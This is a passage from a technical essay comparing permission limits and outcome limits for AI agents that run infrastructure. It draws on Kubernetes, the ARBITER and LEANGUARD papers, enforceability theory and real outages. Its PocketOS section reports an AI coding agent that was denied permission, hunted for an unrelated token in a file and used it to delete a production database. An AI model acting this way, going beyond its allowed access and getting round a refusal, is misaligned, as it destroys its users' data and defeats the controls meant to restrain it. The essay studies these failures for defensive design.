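A quota is only a ceiling, so an agent that deletes every pod in the namespace stays within it. The quota also doesn't affect existing resources, so lowering it below current usage leaves the namespace outside G until somebody removes some of them. An agent can also fail to notice that the quota has blocked part of a change. Most pods come from a deployment, an object that specifies how many copies of a program Kubernetes should keep running. If an agent creates a deployment too large for the quota, Kubernetes accepts the deployment and then fails to create some of its pods, so an agent that reads only the first reply will think the change worked. According to the documentation, administrators should also restrict who can edit or delete the quota, so this outcome limit relies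 on a permission limit.

A disruption budget sets the minimum number or share of a program's pods that must stay available. The Kubernetes documentation suggests a minimum of 90% for a web frontend whose owner doesn't want to lose more than 10% of its capacity. For the pool of twenty servers, that minimum is 18 whatever the load, so the budget, like the fixed cap on removals, is too strict at night and too loose at peak load.

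Kubernetes' *Disruptions* works through an example with three pods on three machines and a budget that requires two pods to be available. An administrator empties the first machine for a kernel upgrade. Kubernetes evicts the pod there and starts a replacement on the second machine. Until the replacement is ready, only two pods are available, so an attempt to empty another machine has to wait. Once it is ready, the administrator tries to empty the second machine, which now holds two of the three pods. Kubernetes evicts one and refuses to evict the other. If no remaining machine has room for the next replacement, the upgrade stops until somebody adds a machine. The budget sets no rate, but it controls the pace of the upgrade because evictions have to wait for healthy replacements. A rate limit would let evictions continue on schedule even if the replacements didn't start.

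Crashed pods count against the budget, which avoids the gap in SRSly's concurrency example. The budget can't prevent a crash, but it allows fewer deliberate removals afterwards.

The check, however, happens only when a program asks for an eviction. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* lists the possible replies: the control plane permits the eviction, refuses it for now because of the budget, or reports a faulty setup. If no budget covers the pod, the control plane always permits the eviction. Deleting the pod directly, deleting its whole deployment, or changing the intended number of copies bypasses the budget. If an agent lowers that number from 20 to 14, a 90% floor falls from 18 to 13. A disruption budget is therefore a precondition on one command, even though its author writes it as a condition on the whole pool. To make it hold against an agent, the owner has to withhold permission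 for the other commands that have the same effect. The advice in Kubernetes' documentation for evictions that stay stuck includes waiting a while and then deleting the pod directly, which an agent might well copy.

A disruption budget can block repairs when the system is already outside its limits. By default, an administrator who tries to empty a machine has to wait for a broken application to become healthy, which may never happen. Kubernetes recommends a setting that always allows the eviction of unhealthy pods. These pods aren't serving anyone, so evicting them lets repairs proceed without reducing the number of available pods.

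*KEP-4563*, a proposal for a richer Kubernetes eviction interface, says these budgets are sufficient for basic applications with many similar copies, but that evictions otherwise take no account of what the application is doing. If a program has only one copy, its owner can set the permitted number of missing pods to zero. Kubernetes then refuses every eviction, and the administrator has to talk to the owner.

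### ARBITER

ARBITER applies these checks to repairs that a language model proposes. Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, let a planner diagnose why a Kubernetes service has missed its latency target and suggest one action. The planner can be a set of rules or a language model, and neither has authority to change the cluster. It has to submit a typed action, a structured record with fixed fields and permitted ranges, in place of a free command. The fields include the target, the preconditions, the expected effect, the period for watching the result and the condition for undoing it. The controller accepts four actions:

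| Action | Largest change in one plan | Automatic undo |
|---|---|---|
| Add copies of a service | 1 copy | yes |
| Give a service more processor time | 0.1 of a core | yes |
| Evict a pod | 1 pod | no |
| Return to an earlier program version | no added capacity | no |

ARBITER's deterministic software first checks the record against permission limits: whether the action is on the list, whether an operator has barred the target, and whether the size is within the cap. Just before execution, it checks the live cluster. A plan that adds capacity must fit the namespace's resource quota, and an eviction must fit the disruption budget. ARBITER takes both of these outcome limits from Kubernetes. They matter because the cap applies to each plan separately. Ten plans in a row could add ten copies, and only the quota limits the total. Another gate limits how many plans may run at once, and a further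 one can confine changes to a maintenance window.

For the first two actions, ARBITER saves the old number of copies and the old processor allocation before changing them. It then monitors readiness, Kubernetes' signal that a pod can take requests. If readiness stays worse beyond a grace period, ARBITER restores the saved values. A pod can be ready and still slow, so this check could miss a repair that worsens latency, the problem ARBITER is meant to fix. The saved state doesn't include customer data, and none of the four actions deletes any directly.

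Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested ARBITER by injecting faults into a four-machine cluster running a social-network benchmark of about 25 services, with five runs per condition. One fault was a bad new version of a service that either used too much processor time or waited before answering. The rule-based planner restored the old version in all ten runs, about 80 seconds after the fault began. Kubernetes' usual autoscaler, which adds copies when processor use is high, made five copies of the version that used too much processor time. It did nothing about the version that waited, and the service handled 183 of 400 requests a second, compared with 398 under ARBITER.

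Another fault slowed a service deep in the chain, but users saw the delay at the entry point. Both the rules and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right service in all five runs. In a test where one pod hogged a shared machine, ARBITER completed a safe eviction every time, but latency was no better than with the autoscaler.

These runs mainly test whether the planner picks the right repair. To test the limits themselves, Habibi and Leon-Garcia gave the checker eleven adversarial inputs, and it rejected all of them. The inputs included unknown actions such as deleting a namespace, requests for 99 copies and for 50 processor cores, malformed records and empty ones. The checker can detect each of these from the record alone. The eleven inputs don't appear to include the harder case for an outcome limit, which is a correctly formed action of permitted size that would damage this particular system in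 its current state. The checker allowed 77 of 78 recorded answers from language models and denied one, which asked for three extra copies. The paper doesn't report how often the readiness check triggered an undo, or whether the undo worked. The test program approved every plan that passed the checker, so no person judged the plans.

Having only four actions makes these guarantees much easier to give. ARBITER can save the old state because the two numbers an action will change are known in advance. An operations agent might also need to move traffic, edit configurations or restart databases, and each would require its own checks and undo procedure. Habibi and Leon-Garcia leave traffic changes and undo conditions based on latency to later versions.

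### Stating a rule formally and proving the checker

Software that checks a rule can itself contain errors, and a checker that misreads its own rule will allow what the rule forbids. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, reduce this risk by writing the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They treat each tool call as a proposed transition between states. The decision depends on the call a, the evidence o that trusted software extracts from the current state, and the history H of earlier events:

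allow (a, o, H) if and only if
at least one permit holds, and
every requirement holds, and
no prohibition holds, and
every check runs without error.

The earlier precondition for the twenty servers could become a permit and a requirement:

permit: the tool is remove_server and the pool is "web"

requirement: 100 × (n − 1) ≥ 1.2 × load

The last condition of the formula matters when the monitoring system is down. A poorly written program might treat a missing load value as zero and approve any removal. LEANGUARD denies the call because it can't evaluate the requirement.

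With the history, rules can depend on past events as well as the current state. LEANGUARD has operators to check whether a condition held at the previous relevant event, whether something happened at some earlier time, and whether a condition has held ever since a particular event, each with an optional time window. An operations team could use them to permit a database change only if a backup finished within the last hour.

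Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every history, the program that evaluates the rules returns "allow" exactly when the formula is true. From this they derive that the agent can't cause a transition that the policy denies, provided that the evidence reflects the real state and every consequential call passes through the checker.

The proof doesn't show that the policy is right. In the server example, it guarantees that the inequality was true of the evidence when LEANGUARD checked it. A guarantee about the outcome needs a second proof, that for every state s

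if the requirement holds in s, then T(s, action) is in G.

That proof depends on a correct model of how removing a server affects the infrastructure, which Lean can't provide. People also have to translate the policy into Lean. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft the rules, then corrected them by hand. The proofs wouldn't reveal a mistake in that translation.

When an action takes effect in an outside system, LEANGUARD records a reservation before it runs the tool, because no single atomic write can cover both the check and the change. Later decisions take the reservation into account, and it stays in place if the tool never reports whether it succeeded. For an agent that removes servers, a timed-out request would still count as a removal, so the agent couldn't use the same allowance twice.

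The main test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The policies for its 43 tools took 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean. Across 1,390 runs with five Qwen models, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. Of these, 14 broke a rule about the current state, such as canceling a flight that had already left, and 17 broke a rule about the order of events. With LEANGUARD there were no forbidden calls, which follows from the design, since only approved calls run. The effect on task completion is more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% when it simply refused calls, and 70.9% when each refusal named the broken rule and included a hint. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% could be due to chance.

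Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on the same tasks. Forbidden calls took effect in 36 runs with Progent and in 28 without any guard, which isn't a significant difference. Most of the calls that got through broke rules about state or order, which Progent's conditions can't express. The comparison favors LEANGUARD, because its own policy defines what counts as forbidden, but one would expect this pattern of misses from a permission limit.

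A refusal can also come with a correction. In one of the paper's examples, an account has used 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent asks to spend 70. If the task permits a smaller amount, Lean can return 40 with a proof that the policy allows it. This method repaired 88 of 252 refusals on τ²-bench caused by wrong argument values, typically in about 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran it only on recorded refusals, so no agent has yet received such a correction during a task. An operations broker could presumably use the same method to reduce a request for three servers to two.

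The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents under attack. With LEANGUARD, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The guarded sessions had no permission to write anything, which probably explains much of both changes. For DTap, Sankar and colleagues reviewed descriptions of 199 tools, each stating what the tool does to which resources. LEANGUARD blocked any call whose effect wasn't covered by a description. It blocked 5,792 calls for this reason, almost half of them general shell commands. An operations agent that works mainly through kubectl would face the same refusals until somebody had described what each command does to the system.

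## Which harms does each kind of limit miss?

Progent, Kubernetes' eviction check and LEANGUARD each examine the next action and either allow or refuse it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what this kind of checker can enforce, however good its rules are. Such a checker cannot enforce some of what people who run a service care about most, including that the service eventually recovers.

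### What refusing can enforce

In Schneider's model, a monitor watches a program's steps and halts the program just before a step that would break the policy. A broker usually refuses the step and lets the agent try something else, but Schneider notes that this doesn't make more policies enforceable.

Such a monitor sees only one run of the program, so the policy must judge each run on its own. It can't see the future, so it can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put things right. It also has to act at some definite moment, so every violation must show up after finitely many steps. Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property. Informally, it requires that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, if a run breaks the policy, then

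some finite beginning of the run already breaks it, and no continuation can repair the breach.

Permission limits have this form because the bad event is a single forbidden operation. The rule that no command may take a pool below 18 servers also has this form.

The rule "the service recovers" does not have this form, because no finite run violates it. However long an outage has lasted, a later step could still end it. Schneider illustrates the problem with a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, after an agent has moved traffic out of a data center for a repair, a broker can refuse every command except the one that moves the traffic back, but it can't make the agent send that command. The agent may have crashed or run out of time, as in SRE-Marathon's long runs.

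Adding a deadline doesn't make a required outcome enforceable. "The service recovers within ten minutes" is a safety property, since an outage that passes the ten-minute mark is a definite bad event, but no monitor can stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and shows that a policy is enforceable only if every violation happens at a preventable event. "No login for three time units after a failure" meets this condition because the monitor can block the login, but "Deliver within three time units of every request" doesn't, because the violation happens at a clock tick, which the monitor can only observe.

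By this test, many invariants in operations work aren't enforceable as written. For example, "the pool always has at least 18 healthy servers" can fail while the agent is idle, because a broker can observe a server crash or a rise in customers' traffic but can't prevent either. The enforceable version is that no command passing through the broker may take the pool below 18 healthy servers. An outcome limit therefore protects the service from the people and programs that operate it, but not from hardware failures or surges in demand, which need other defenses such as spare capacity.

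Some monitors can insert steps of their own and suppress the program's steps, as well as refuse. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that these monitors can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties, including ones that a run may break for a while and then satisfy again. ARBITER's automatic undo is an example of an inserted step, because the controller itself restores the old number of copies. However, a monitor can only insert a repair that somebody has prepared, and during an unfamiliar outage the agent is still trying to find the repair.

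Schneider also points out that refusing more actions never breaks a safety property. A broker that refuses everything therefore enforces every safety property, but the service stays broken. So a claim that a limit stopped every harmful action means little without a count of its false denials.

### How permitted steps add up

Schneider describes a monitor as an automaton, a simple machine with several states. Each step of the program moves the automaton to its next state, unless the current state has no move for that step, in which case the automaton rejects the step. The rule "send no message after reading a file" needs two states, one for before the program reads a file and one for after.

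A fixed list of permissions allows or blocks each action regardless of what came before, so an agent can repeat allowed actions any number of times and combine them in any order. If any sequence of allowed actions leads to a bad state, the list can't prevent the agent from reaching it, as when the agent removed six servers one at a time. Removing permissions prevents this only if it blocks every such sequence, including those nobody has thought of.

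An outcome limit can block the action that would cause a harm but still let the system reach a state where the harm is unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety checks for control systems, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles an hour. The car satisfies the rule against collisions because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time to avoid the wall.

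Control engineers therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the rules now, from a safe set. A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system can always stay inside by taking some available action. The largest safe set is called the viability kernel. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a gap between the constraint set and the viability kernel as typical for moving robots. If the environment can interfere, the system must be able to stay inside the safe set even when the environment does the worst it can within stated bounds.

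Computer infrastructure can have the same gap because some repairs are slow. Suppose a database must keep at least 5% of its disk free, customers' writes fill 1% of the disk each minute, and attaching a larger disk takes ten minutes. To relieve another machine, an agent asks to move a second database onto this disk, which would cut the free space from 20% to 12%. The broker allows the move because 12% is above the 5% limit. The free space reaches the limit seven minutes after the move, but moving the second database back would also take ten minutes. Even if either repair began immediately after the move, it would finish three minutes too late unless somebody blocked customers' writes.

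To stop the move, the rule would have to require 15%, which is the original 5% plus ten minutes of writes. That number depends on a forecast of demand and the repair time, and the original rule included neither. A permission limit would stop the move only if it barred the agent from moving databases at all.

### When the agent can change permissions

Operations work often includes creating accounts for programs and assigning roles to them. An agent with these powers could gain a right nobody meant it to have, perhaps through a series of individually reasonable changes. Before granting such powers, a security team would like to know whether any sequence of permitted changes could let the agent, for example, delete the backups. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no general method can answer this question.

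An access matrix represents a system's permissions. It has a row for each subject, meaning a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right "leaks" if a command can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

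The proof constructs a matrix whose commands imitate an arbitrary computer program. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the program's memory, and each subject's rights to itself represent what is stored there. One particular right appears only if the program reaches its final state. Since no method can determine whether every program will reach its final state, none can determine whether a right will leak in every permission system.

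Harrison and colleagues stress that a particular system can still be proved safe despite the theorem. They show that an algorithm can always answer the question if each command makes only one change to the matrix, although they admit that such systems aren't realistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the 1976 proof of how hard this restricted case is.) The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a specific system, also presented in 1976 by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, for which finding the answer takes time proportional to the system's size. An algorithm can also answer the question if no command can create anything, but a large system may need an impractical amount of computation.

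The simplest precaution is to deny the agent the power to grant rights or create identities, so that it cannot directly change the access matrix. It could still influence someone who has that power. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes agents that have no access to sensitive data but may approve access for others. A review that checks each agent's permissions separately can miss this indirect influence.

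Parisel proposes drawing a graph of the agents before deployment. An arrow runs from one agent to another if their permissions reach across sufficiently distant or sensitive parts of the company, and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages. The review then counts everything an agent could reach through these arrows as part of its effective autonomy. This screening method is deliberately cautious, as an arrow doesn't prove that one agent can control another. Parisel demonstrates it only on an illustrative company.

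An outcome limit can instead restrict who holds permissions, because permissions are part of the system's state. The security team could require that only two named engineers may ever hold the right to delete backups, and the broker would refuse any grant that breaks this condition. The 1976 theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns predicting whether a forbidden grant will ever become possible. The broker only needs to check the matrix when a grant is proposed, provided that every grant passes through the broker.

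### Why conditions on states miss leaks

Conditions on the servers' state miss a stolen password, and a condition on a record of everything the agent reads and writes can miss one too. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows that even a complete record of one run can't settle whether a secret has leaked.

The main example is noninterference, a standard definition of secrecy for systems where only some users have access to secrets. Under this definition, deleting every command from the users with access must not change anything the other users observe. Testing this requires comparing two runs, the one that happened and the one without those commands.

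Suppose an operations agent reads logs containing customers' data and then posts "payments are slow" on a public status page. If it would have posted this whatever the logs contained, the post reveals nothing about the customers. But if it posts this only when a particular customer's payments are failing, anyone who knows that can infer from the post that they are failing. The day's record contains the same post in both cases.

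Clarkson and Schneider call a policy about a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Some promises about availability are hyperproperties too. "The mean response time over all runs is below one second" can't be judged from a single run, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. An operator can avoid this by setting a target for each run instead, but a secrecy policy can't be replaced as easily with a rule about single runs.

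Refusing actions can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. If some of its options are removed so that it always outputs the secret bit, every remaining run was already possible, but the system now reveals the secret. Removing possible runs can never make a system violate a safety property. An outcome limit could leak information similarly. If a broker refuses to reboot a machine because a customer's virtual machine is running on it, the agent learns from the refusal that the customer is active. This probably doesn't matter for a company's own agent, but it could matter for an agent that works for a different customer.

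Permission limits avoid this problem by enforcing a rule stricter than secrecy. "The agent may not read the password table" is a rule about single runs, and a monitor can enforce it. An agent that never reads the table can't pass on the passwords, unless a log or backup it may read contains a copy. Schneider noted in 2000 that monitors meant to prevent information flow work this way. The stricter rule also causes false denials by blocking harmless reads, such as checking whether the table is corrupted, so the agent may be unable to diagnose a fault in the login service.

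### Two accidents at Google

The two accidents that Perot and Schulman describe involved people and scripts doing routine work. Neither account mentions an intruder or a stolen credential, so the commands presumably ran with valid authority.

In one incident, an engineer tried to erase the disks in a single rack of Google's content delivery network, but a bug made the selection query match every machine in the network. Users' queries slowed, Google's internal network became congested, and cleaning up took two days of manual work.

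A credential that covered only the intended rack would have stopped this, but only if the erasure service checked it against each machine on the final list. Checking the text of the engineer's request would not have been enough, because the error appeared when the query ran. Google would also have had to set the credential's scope from a separate source, such as the rack's number, because a scope derived from the same faulty query would have covered the whole network too.

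The outcome limit would cap the share of delivery machines out of service in each data center. It could be modeled on SRSly's 5% limit on rebooting machines, but it would have to count each erased machine until that machine serves users again. A rebooted machine soon returns to work, while an erased one stays useless until somebody reinstalls it. If the cap counted only machines being erased at that moment, successive batches could erase them all. The engineer was working by hand, so the check belonged in the erasure service itself; a check inside an automated workflow would not have applied to the request.

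The other accident involved the switches that Google used as tunneling load balancers. A Google script sent retired switches to be decommissioned. When the data behind the script changed, the script began to classify every load balancer as retired. By luck, the load balancers kept serving traffic, because the devices had received no signal that they had been decommissioned.

The most natural permission would have failed here. A rule letting the script decommission only retired switches would have permitted every one of these requests if it took "retired" from the same data. A list of specific switches that a person had approved would have worked, as would a rule excluding all load balancers. But someone would have had to foresee the mix-up to write that exclusion, and staff would have needed another way to decommission load balancers that really were old.

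A rule requiring a minimum number of working load balancers in each data center would also have stopped the script, as long as the checker counted the devices that were carrying traffic. If it had used the faulty records, it might have found no active load balancers to protect. SRSly's hourly rate limit avoids this problem by counting requests, but it would only have slowed the script.

A monitor that undoes changes when users' experience gets worse would not have helped at first, because users were unaffected. The check had to be in the decommissioning service and run before the change. Perot and Schulman draw a similar conclusion from the two accidents. The root causes were completely different, but both accidents did their damage through the same few services, and Google found it easier to guard those services than to fix every script that used them.

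### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database on April 24, 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a volume (a virtual disk) at the cloud provider Railway.

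The agent had been working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (April 25, 2026), a retelling, describes how the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It lacked permission to do that, so it searched for another credential and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing custom web domains. Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, April 29) confirms the main steps. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, the token gave access to the entire account, and one API call deleted the production volume.

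The reports differ on what happened to the data, mainly because they describe different days. The day after the deletion, PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the call had deleted the database and all its volume-level backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported around April 30 that Railway's first messages to PocketOS indicated it couldn't recover either of them. By April 29, however, Railway had recovered the database, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in its interface. The lasting harm was therefore an outage of a few days at most, rather than permanent data loss.

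Whether a narrower token would have prevented the deletion depends on what it restricted. Abdelwahab says that a suitable scope already existed and that Railway's interface didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace, or a single project, down to one environment such as staging. As Abdelwahab describes them, these scopes limit where a token works but not which operations it can perform. A token confined to staging would have blocked the call. But the token was meant for managing domains, and if those included the production domains, even a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete its volumes. The job also called for a limit on operations, such as allowing only domain changes. The fine-grained permissions Railway offers to outside apps seem closer to this.

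Another permission limit restricts who can use the token. If Railway had tied the token to a secret key, as in Silverlock's design, this agent could not have used a token left in a file. Railway's API would have had to enforce either limit, because the agent sent an ordinary web request from the command line. A list of permitted tools inside Cursor would have helped only if it also covered every command that can send such a request.

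Railway already had the relevant outcome limit, but only on its dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. A volume deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the API deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. The rule is now roughly that a deleted volume must stay recoverable for two days, no matter who deletes it or how.

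This rule would have protected PocketOS's data but not its service, because the production database would still have been unavailable until somebody reversed the deletion. To prevent the outage, the API would have to block the deletion of any volume that a running production service is using. It would need a reliable record of which volumes those are, but Abdelwahab concedes that an API may treat production and staging the same.

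Schneider had warned about such gaps when discussing the rule against sending messages after reading a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and the rule works only if its author has found them all. Railway's delay covered the route that people normally used, but the agent took the one meant for scripts.

A Railway customer had made a related mistake eleven days earlier, apparently without an agent. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer explains that two volumes were attached at the same place, which stopped the database from starting. On April 13, the customer deleted one of them through the same API call, but it was the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The discussion doesn't record any recovery.

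Narrowing the token's permissions would not have helped this customer. The intended repair was to delete a volume in that project, so a token that allowed the repair could probably have deleted either volume. Only a permission limited to one specific volume would have protected the other, and the customer, who had confused the two, might well have chosen the wrong one. The 48-hour delay would have kept the data recoverable without anyone having to know in advance which volume mattered.

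Railway also has its own agent, which according to Abdelwahab must stage every destructive change for the user to review. In late May 2026, danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that the agent had deleted a database. An automated reply, based on the user's screenshots, said the deletion had been discarded before it took effect. If so, the review step worked, but the user didn't realize it had prevented the deletion. Another user, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the agent had deleted a disk while investigating a connection error. Nobody from Railway confirmed or disputed this in the discussion, so the report is only weak evidence that the review step can fail.

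### Harms and limits compared

The table assumes that the rules are correct and that every relevant command passes through the checker.

| Harm | Permission limit | Outcome limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or passing on a secret | Stops it by denying the read, along with some harmless reads | Misses it |
| Acting outside the task, as at PocketOS | Stops it if the credential covers only the task's operations and resources | Stops it only if the result breaks a listed condition |
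| Choosing the wrong target within the task, as in the deletion of April 13 | Usually misses it | Stops it or keeps it reversible, if a condition protects the target |
| Selecting far too many targets, as at Google | Stops it if the permitted list doesn't come from the same faulty data | Stops it if the count is reliable and covers the whole pool |
| Adding up permitted actions to a bad total | Misses it | Stops it if the count includes everyone's actions |
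| Entering a permitted state with no safe next step | Misses it | Stops it only if the rule looks far enough ahead |
| Gaining new permissions | Stops it if the agent can neither grant rights nor get others to grant them | Stops it if the rule treats permissions as part of the state |
| Crashes and surges in demand | Misses them | Misses them, but can refuse commands that would make them worse |
| Abandoning a repair halfway | Misses it | Misses it, unless the broker can finish or undo the repair itself |

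## What happens when the rules are incomplete or out of date?

The table of harms assumed correct rules and a checker that sees every relevant command. In practice, a rule can be missing, too strict, or based on an outdated record of the system, and an action can bypass the checker. All four failures affect both permission-based and outcome-based limits.

| Failure | Permission limit | Outcome limit |
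|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Nobody granted the right to restore a backup, so the repair fails | Nobody required deleted volumes to stay recoverable, so the data is gone |
| Rule too tight | The credential expires halfway through a repair | All twenty servers in a pool of twenty must stay healthy |
| Old state | A cached token still works after its owner revokes it | Two agents each count 19 servers, and each removes one |
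| Route around the check | The agent finds another token in a file | The agent deletes a pod instead of requesting its eviction |

### Rules that are too tight

Suppose the owner of a pool of twenty servers sets a disruption budget that requires all twenty to be available. Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application* explains that this permits no voluntary evictions. If an agent tries to empty a machine for an upgrade, the operation never completes. The service runs normally, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone needs to do maintenance.

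A budget can also become this tight without anyone editing it. A minimum of 18 allows two removals from a pool of 20. If traffic falls and the team shrinks the pool to 18, the same budget blocks all maintenance. Kubernetes therefore recommends setting the number of pods that may be missing, so that the minimum adjusts to the size of the pool. If two may be missing, the minimum falls from 18 to 16 when the pool shrinks to 18. But as with a percentage, an agent that can shrink the pool can also lower the minimum.

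Some mistakes are harder to see in the rule's text. If two budgets cover the same pod, Kubernetes refuses to evict it, even if either budget alone would allow the eviction. A budget's selector determines which pods it covers. An empty selector covered no pods in an older version of the interface but covers every pod in the namespace in the current one, so a team that copied such a budget into the new version unchanged would start restricting evictions across the whole namespace.

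A rule can also be too strict because the system doesn't record the facts that would satisfy it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five general rules written in a formal logic for conditions on past events. Each rule requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data, making a payment or changing a configuration. When a monitor checked recorded agent runs from AgentDojo against these rules, it flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

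The recordings contain no approvals, so a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. In the banking tasks, where legitimate users also move money, the monitor caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the recordings rather than the rules' logic, and for these five rules that seems right. An operations team would have the same problem if its engineers approved changes in a chat channel the broker can't read. The study replayed old runs without running an agent, so it measures how often a monitor would flag a run, not how many tasks would fail.

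### Decisions based on old state

The two agents that each see 19 healthy servers, in a pool that needs 18, act in this order:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Healthy servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | counts 19 | | 19 |
| 2 | | counts 19 | 19 |
| 3 | removes server 7 | | 18 |
| 4 | | removes server 12 | 17 |

Each agent obeyed the rule according to its own count. Database researchers call this write skew. The $100,000 shared budget in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* can fail the same way if one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000, because each purchase fits within the budget but together they total $105,000.

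The agents have to check whether the shared count has changed, because they change different server records. Server 12's record stays the same after agent A removes server 7, so agent B would miss the removal if it checked only that record.

In October 2025, an outdated check caused a large outage at AWS, in a system run by ordinary automation rather than AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the company maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, its database service. One program regularly writes a new plan for which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

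That night, one Enactor was unusually slow because it had to retry several updates. Another applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check had passed long before. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to. New connections to DynamoDB failed for almost three hours, and knock-on faults in other services lasted into the next afternoon.

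Each address update was a transaction, so the Enactors could not leave an endpoint with a mix of two plans. But they checked the plan's age outside those transactions. If they had checked it again inside each one, they would have rejected the old plan. An outcome limit requiring every endpoint to have at least one address would probably also have prevented the outage, if it had applied to the clean-up program.

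Later in the same incident, health checks failed on working servers because their network settings hadn't arrived yet, and the automation took the servers out of service. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, which caps the loss even when the health data is wrong. A similar limit would also have slowed Google's script when it mistook working load balancers for retired ones.

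### ShiftGuard

A simple defense against acting on outdated information is to refuse an action whenever anything has changed since the agent last looked, but in a busy system this would block a lot of safe work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different checks distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Its test system, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen infrastructure operations, including restarting a job, rolling back a release, deleting a stored file and revoking a role.

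For each operation, ShiftGuard stages races, in which another program changes something between the agent's read and its write. Every harmful race has a harmless counterpart. In one example, an agent is trying to promote a data snapshot, which means making it the one in use. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation and that its record is at version 17. In the harmful race, the snapshot then fails a new validation, which moves the record to version 18. In one harmless race, an audit program updates an unrelated field, which also moves the record to version 18. In another harmless race, a program writes a monitoring note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17.

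ShiftGuard applies one of three guards at the moment of the write:

- The epoch guard refuses if anything in the system has changed.
- The version guard refuses if the version of the record the agent read has changed.
- The predicate guard checks the conditions for the action again, such as whether the snapshot is still valid, and ignores other changes.

Zheng and colleagues implemented the operations in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They ran 3,520 scripted trials with each guard and used a separate checker to determine from the database's log whether the resulting changes were safe.

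| Guard | Harmless races blocked | Safe completion | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Epoch | 100% | 29.0% | 0% |
| Version, as recorded by the runtime | 80% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Predicate | 0% | 74.4% | 0% |

Safe completion counts every trial that ends in the right state, even if the other program produced that state. Including those trials adds about 20 percentage points to each guard's figure, which is how the predicate guard can score higher than no guard. The percentages also depend on the mix of races, which the experimenters set. In a second test, sixteen programs changed records at random times, and 70% of the changes were harmless. In that test, 77.8% of attempts completed safely under the predicate guard, 33.5% under the version guard and 3.5% under the epoch guard.

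When changes were timed at random, an ordinary check shortly before the write allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. That rose to 45.5% when the experimenters placed the change in the small gap between the check and the write. The gap is therefore rarely a problem in a fast local database, but it can be a serious one if a step takes as long as the slow Enactor's did.

Permission checks can be out of date in the same way. In one setup, a separate service approved the action before the database made the change. When somebody revoked the approval in between, the database still made the change, which made 9.1% of all trials unsafe.

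### A version number supplied by the model

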